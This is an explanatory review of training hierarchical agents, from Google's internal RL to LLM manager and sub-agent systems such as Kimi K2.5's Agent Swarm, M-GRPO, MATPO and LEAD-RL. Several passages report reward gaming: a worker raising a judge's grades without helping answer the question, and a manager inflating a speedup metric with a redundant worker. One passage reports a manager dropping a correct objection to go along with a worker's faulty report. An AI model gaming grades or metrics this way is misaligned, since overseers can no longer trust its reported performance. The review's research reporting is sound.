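*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google called *internal RL*. Its worker is a sequence model trained to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

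The researchers first checked whether the model had learned to represent those goals anyway. A sequence model passes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, from layer to layer. A simple linear classifier could read the expert's current goal from these activations. The researchers then used the correct labels to train one matrix U for each goal. Inserted about halfway through the network, the matrix changes the activations e as follows:

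e ← e + Ue

With the matrix for one colour in place, the model produced the actions for walking to that colour. Switching matrices in the right order solved new, longer tasks at a high rate without changing the model.

A second network, the *metacontroller*, then learned to produce such matrices without labels. It has three parts:

1. An encoder reads a whole recording, including the steps still to come, and proposes a short code z̃_t at each step.
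2. A gate β_t, between 0 and 1, controls how far the new code replaces the old one: z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code z_t into a matrix.

Kobayashi and colleagues froze the sequence model and trained these parts to improve its predictions, with a penalty on the amount of information in the codes. After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the expert moved on to a new goal. The gate learned sensible timing without a penalty on switching, whereas option-critic needs either such a penalty or a margin to stop its options from collapsing.

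The encoder cannot be used in a live task because it reads future activations. For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced it with a policy that reads only the activations so far and outputs a code. This policy is the manager, and the code is its goal. Everything else stays frozen, including the gate, so the environment reward cannot change the rule for how long goals last. The worker has already learned from the recordings and receives no reward at this stage.

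### The grid and ant tasks

In the grid task, the agent moves around a 7×7 grid with four walls and must step on coloured squares in a set order. The recordings show sequences of six colours, built from four fixed pairs. The test sequence has twelve colours, or six pairs, in an order not found in the recordings. In the ant task, a simulated robot has up to 500 steps to visit four coloured areas in order, but the recordings cover only three at a time. In both tasks, the reward is 1 for a complete sequence and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode.

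When the sequence model acted alone, with the usual random variation in each action, it completed a test task about once in a million attempts. It reproduced recorded sequences but hardly ever combined their parts in a new order. A manager that picked among the four goals at random would succeed far more often. If the worker always carried out those goals, they would complete the ant task once in 256 (4⁴) attempts and the grid task once in 4,096 (4⁶).

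Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- reinforcement learning on the sequence model's individual actions
- CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings
- internal RL with the gate forced open, so that the manager set a new code at every step
- internal RL with a metacontroller and a sequence model that had trained together from the start

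The version with the gate forced open succeeded fairly often at first but did not improve. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that lasting goals helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. With a new code at every step, a single reward has to be divided among as many as 500 choices in the ant task, instead of about four. Nachum and colleagues had attributed most of the hierarchy's benefit in their own ant experiments to exploration, so how much each factor contributes evidently depends on the task.

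In the last alternative, the two networks were trained together end to end. The gate usually opened once at the start of a recording and then stayed shut, so a single code covered the whole task. Reinforcement learning on those codes then had a success rate close to zero. But the joint training only involved predicting recorded actions, and no version used the environment reward to adjust both levels. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pretraining the worker before adding a manager, but it doesn't test whether the worker should stay frozen afterwards.

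The setting is also small and controlled. The researchers trained their models from scratch on recordings made for these tasks, and each test only rearranges goals from those recordings. A task that needed an unfamiliar movement would be much harder for a frozen worker. Kobayashi and colleagues write that the method's overwhelming success "must still be taken with care", and they have not yet tried it on large language models.

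### Delegating in words

With language models, the goal can be a written instruction, so the manager doesn't need access to the worker's activations. The manager reads a user's question, writes a subtask and sends it to a worker, usually called a *sub-agent*. The worker has its own instructions and tools, such as a search engine, and returns a report. The manager then delegates again or answers the question.

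A goal lasts until the worker reports back or reaches a limit rather than for a fixed horizon, so it may take three searches or fifty. The manager can also set several goals at once for different workers, so one run may involve a single worker and another dozens. The environment reward usually comes only at the end of the run and depends on whether the final answer is correct.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, point out that web pages quickly fill a single agent's context and that irrelevant text in them disrupts its later decisions. Delegation helps here in a way it does not in the ant tasks, because a worker keeps those pages in its own context and returns only a summary. This resembles information hiding in the 1992 system, where a manager did not observe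 the choices made below it.

### Managers over frozen workers

Freezing the workers is the simpler way to train such a system. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) presents Puppeteer, whose manager picks one agent from a fixed pool at each step, based on the task and the results so far. The agents need no extensive retraining. The manager's choices are closer to options than to feudal goals, because they specify which agent acts next rather than what it should achieve.

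In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a manager that supplies each subtask with an instruction, the relevant background, a set of tools and a language model to do the work. They tested the effect of the background on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Based on their success rates at each difficulty level, the system answered 46 questions correctly when the manager selected the background, and 42 when the worker received either no background or all of it. The difference is small, but it suggests that a worker can have too much information as well as too little.

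Before training, AOrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash at both levels correctly answered 80.0% of the GAIA questions, while a simple single agent using the same model correctly answered 49.1%. However, AOrchestra cost $0.79 per question and the single agent $0.07, so the comparison does not show what a single agent could do with the same budget.

Ruan and colleagues then replaced the manager with a much smaller model, and the score fell to 57.0%. Training the smaller model to imitate 2,000 runs by the larger one raised the score to 68.5%. The workers stayed the same, so the gain came from better delegation, but the cost per question also rose from $0.36 to $0.68. AOrchestra's manager learned here from examples, not from environment reward. In a separate experiment, another model revised the manager's written instructions based on the scores and costs of earlier runs. This raised accuracy from 72.1%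 to 75.2% and lowered the cost from $0.70 to $0.57.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learns to delegate through reinforcement learning, in an arrangement that the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls Agent Swarm. According to Kimi's announcement, the manager can direct up to 100 workers over up to 1,500 steps. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public example of a trained manager among the systems in the survey. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products with sub-agents, but Zhang found no public statement on whether their coordination was trained with reinforcement learning.

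Kimi's workers are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. The tutorial site Prompting Guide explains that the workers' actions count as part of the environment's response, so only the manager's decisions produce updates. It says the design is used because a correct answer does not mean that every worker did well, and because training many agents on rare, noisy rewards can be unstable.

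The model card for *Kimi K2.5* reports that a single agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, while Agent Swarm scored 78.4%. But a single agent with context management scored 74.9%, so most of the apparent benefit of delegation on this benchmark is available without a manager. Agent Swarm has a clearer advantage in speed, since *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

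### Comparing the manager's decisions

Many of these systems learn without a critic, by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the system makes several complete runs and calculates each run's advantage as

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight runs earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

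When the workers are frozen, only the manager needs an advantage, so the calculation stays the same even if runs call different numbers of workers. A single number for the whole run is still a crude measure of the manager's decisions.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, try to isolate each decision. Their manager first sets a milestone, such as establishing a particular fact. It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks, assigns each to a worker and specifies which ones depend on others. Independent subtasks run in parallel. Training has four steps:

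1. The system makes several complete runs for each question.
2. It returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans within those runs, keeps the history up to that point, makes the decision again and continues to a new answer. The runs now form trees whose branches share a past.
3. It gives each decision three rewards. One reflects how many of the runs that followed were successful. Another compares their cost with the cost of alternatives from the same history. The third is 1 if the decision was well formed and the workers could execute it, and 0 if not.
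4. It turns each reward into an advantage by comparing milestones with milestones and plans with plans, then combines the three advantages to update the manager. The workers receive no reward.

The branches help because they hold earlier decisions constant and sample the workers' luck several times. The first reward also takes account of how many runs followed a decision. It estimates the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of runs. The formula gives the following values:

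| Successful runs after the decision | Performance reward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.90 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.99 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

A decision that always works earns only slightly more than one that works half the time, and a decision that succeeds in two of eight runs earns more than one that succeeds in its only run. The reward therefore separates decisions that can succeed from those that apparently can't, but it ranks the successful ones poorly.

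On seven benchmarks, the method beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and it was 1.16 to 1.59 times as good on a measure that combines performance with cost. The manager could also use workers that were not part of its training, because it reads a description of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. Adding a worker requires only a new description.

### Training separate managers and workers

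*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains both the manager and the worker with a method called M-GRPO. The two are separate copies of a 30-billion-parameter model. The manager plans and writes the final answer, and the worker searches the web and reads pages.

The manager's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a valid format. An answer in an invalid format earns nothing. The system runs each question eight times and calculates the manager's advantage within those eight runs, as in ordinary GRPO.

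The worker's reward for each subtask has three parts, with weights of 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 for the correctness of the manager's final answer and 0.5 for the quality of the worker's own execution. Another language model grades the quality. If good work gets a grade of 1 and bad work 0, the rewards are:

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask done well | 1.0 | 0.6 |
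| Subtask done badly | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Good work in a failed run therefore earns slightly more than bad work in a successful one. This is a compromise between reward hiding, which would ignore the final answer, and a shared reward, which would ignore the quality of the work. Hong and colleagues call the balance crucial. They argue that putting too much weight on the answer makes the signal noisy, while putting too much on the grade lets a worker improve its grades without helping to answer the question. But their ablations do not vary the weights.

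The number of subtasks differs from run to run, which complicates calculating the worker's advantage. M-GRPO fixes the number at eight per run. If a run has only two subtasks, the system copies them at random until there are eight records, and if a run has eleven, it drops three. It then calculates the average and standard deviation over all 64 records from the eight runs. Without the fixed number, a run with eight subtasks would have four times as much influence as a run with two. But the copies add no new information, and if a run has only one subtask, a single lucky report accounts for eight of the 64 records.

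On GAIA and two other web-research benchmarks, training both the manager and the worker gave better results than training only the manager. Training only the manager gave better results than training a single agent with the worker's tools. Hong and colleagues average three test runs for each result.

The advantage over a single agent is hard to interpret because the two-level system trained two models on twice as many processors. The comparison with a frozen worker keeps the architecture the same, but only the worker that kept learning could benefit from the quality grades, so the grades may account for some of the gain.

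### One model in both roles

Mo and colleagues use a single 14-billion-parameter model as both manager and worker, with different instructions for each role. Their method, MATPO, computes one advantage per run from the final answer and assigns it to the manager and every worker. Like other returns shared between levels, this advantage gives the correct gradient on average but also rewards the bad reports in a successful run.

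MATPO divides each run's contribution by the total length of the text its manager and workers wrote, so that a run with many subtasks doesn't count for more than a run with few.

The comparison with a single agent is cleaner than in M-GRPO, because both systems start from the same model and learn from the same questions:

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions only | 32.2% | 42.6% |
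| WebWalkerQA | 30.1% | 33.0% |
| FRAMES | 56.2% | 63.6% |

The GAIA test has only 103 questions, so the largest gain is about eleven questions. On GAIA and FRAMES, the single agent got worse late in training while MATPO continued to improve. Mo and colleagues suggest that a manager can recover from a failed search by ordering another.

Performance improved substantially when the worker's instructions included the user's original question. The 1992 system hid such information to keep the worker's table of values small, but a pretrained language model has no such table and can use the question to interpret a vague subtask.

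The other finding is that in some runs the manager noticed a problem in a worker's report, then dropped its objection and continued in the wrong direction. The system gives the manager each report formatted as a user message. Mo and colleagues suspect that this makes the manager too compliant, since its earlier training taught it to go along with users. They propose a different format but have not tested one.

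### Crediting each report

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, also train one model in both roles, but they filter the shared advantage before it reaches the workers. In their method, LEAD-RL, another language model reads each report, the evidence behind it and the correct answer, and labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines how much of the run's advantage the worker receives:

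| Label | Run better than average (+1) | Run worse than average (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The filter can only block advantages, so the correctness of the final answer remains the sole source of reward. LEAD-RL then divides each worker's advantage by the number of workers in the run with a nonzero advantage. If there are four, each receives a quarter of its advantage, so calling more workers does not increase their total influence.

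This protects a worker whose useful evidence the manager ignores. But a worker that competently completes a pointless subtask gets a neutral label and is penalized if the run fails. The manager receives the run's advantage unfiltered, so a worker's failure can still make the manager less likely to assign a good subtask.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) objects to filtering credit this way because, when a rule withholds credit from some roles depending on how a run turned out, the update is no longer the gradient of the original reward. The objection is mathematically sound and also applies to LEAD-RL's filter. However, Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing misleading feedback can be worth the distortion.

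They compared four versions of their system on BrowseComp. All three reinforcement-learning versions started from the same model, which had first been trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). The last column counts the steps in the longest chain of work, since workers that run in parallel do not delay each other.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps in the longest chain |
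|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then manager only, workers frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then both, with a shared advantage | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then both, with LEAD-RL's filter | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training only the manager made the system less accurate, and so did training both levels on a shared advantage. As in M-GRPO, training both was better than training only the manager, but here the difference was just 0.6 points. Manager-only training was at a particular disadvantage in this test because both roles share one model. The manager was trained with frozen workers, but the updated model replaced them after training, so the manager was tested with workers it had not trained with.

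LEAD-RL's filter raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the shared advantage and shortened the longest chain by 24.5%. The labels are weaker evidence because the same judge supplied them during training.

Most of the accuracy gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the original model's score with delegation from 58.0% to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning with LEAD-RL added one more percentage point and cut the longest chain by almost 40%, so environment reward mainly made the system's manager and workers more efficient.

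The option to delegate also helped the model only after training. Before training, the model scored 59.0% when it worked alone and 58.0% when it could delegate. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% when it could delegate.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns credit without labels. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which give each participant the average difference its participation makes to the result.

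### Too little delegation and too much

A manager that can do the work itself may never learn to delegate. Kimi's developers call this *serial collapse*. Early in training, a manager that divides a task badly may do worse than one that works alone, so it stops delegating and gets no further practice. The outcome resembles option-critic's collapse into a flat agent.

To fix this, they reward the manager early in training for running workers in parallel. On its own, this reward would encourage it to start workers for no good reason. Zhang's survey gives the full formula, which adds the parallelism reward and a reward for completed subtasks to the task reward. The weights of both additions fall to zero during training, so by the end the manager is trained only on the task reward.

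Measures of parallel work can be misleading in the same way. Wu and colleagues define a system's speedup as the total number of steps divided by the number in the longest chain. Suppose the manager takes 10 steps and two parallel workers take 5 and 20. The total is 35 and the longest chain is 30, so the speedup is 1.17. If the manager adds a third worker that repeats the second worker's 20-step search, the speedup rises to 1.83, although the answer arrives no sooner and the total work has grown by more than half.

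In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The paper concludes that a good manager has to avoid unnecessary waiting and repeated work, not just start more workers.

Methods for reducing needless delegation usually include cost in the reward. Liu and colleagues reward a decision for costing less than its alternatives from the same history, so the manager is not penalised for a question that is expensive however it proceeds. Wu and colleagues use no cost reward. They suggest that more reliable reports reduce the need for follow-up searches, but they did not measure this directly. Researchers have paid less attention to deciding when to stop. None of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, explicitly trains that decision by reinforcement learning.

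Even well-organised delegation may not be worth its cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared single agents with parallel sub-agents on building software repositories. When each agent worked until it declared the task complete, sub-agents added a small gain at several times the cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt of a single agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol recovered part of this gain at a fraction of the cost. On three hard tasks with up to 20 hours of agent time, the sub-agents eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except when their code broke.
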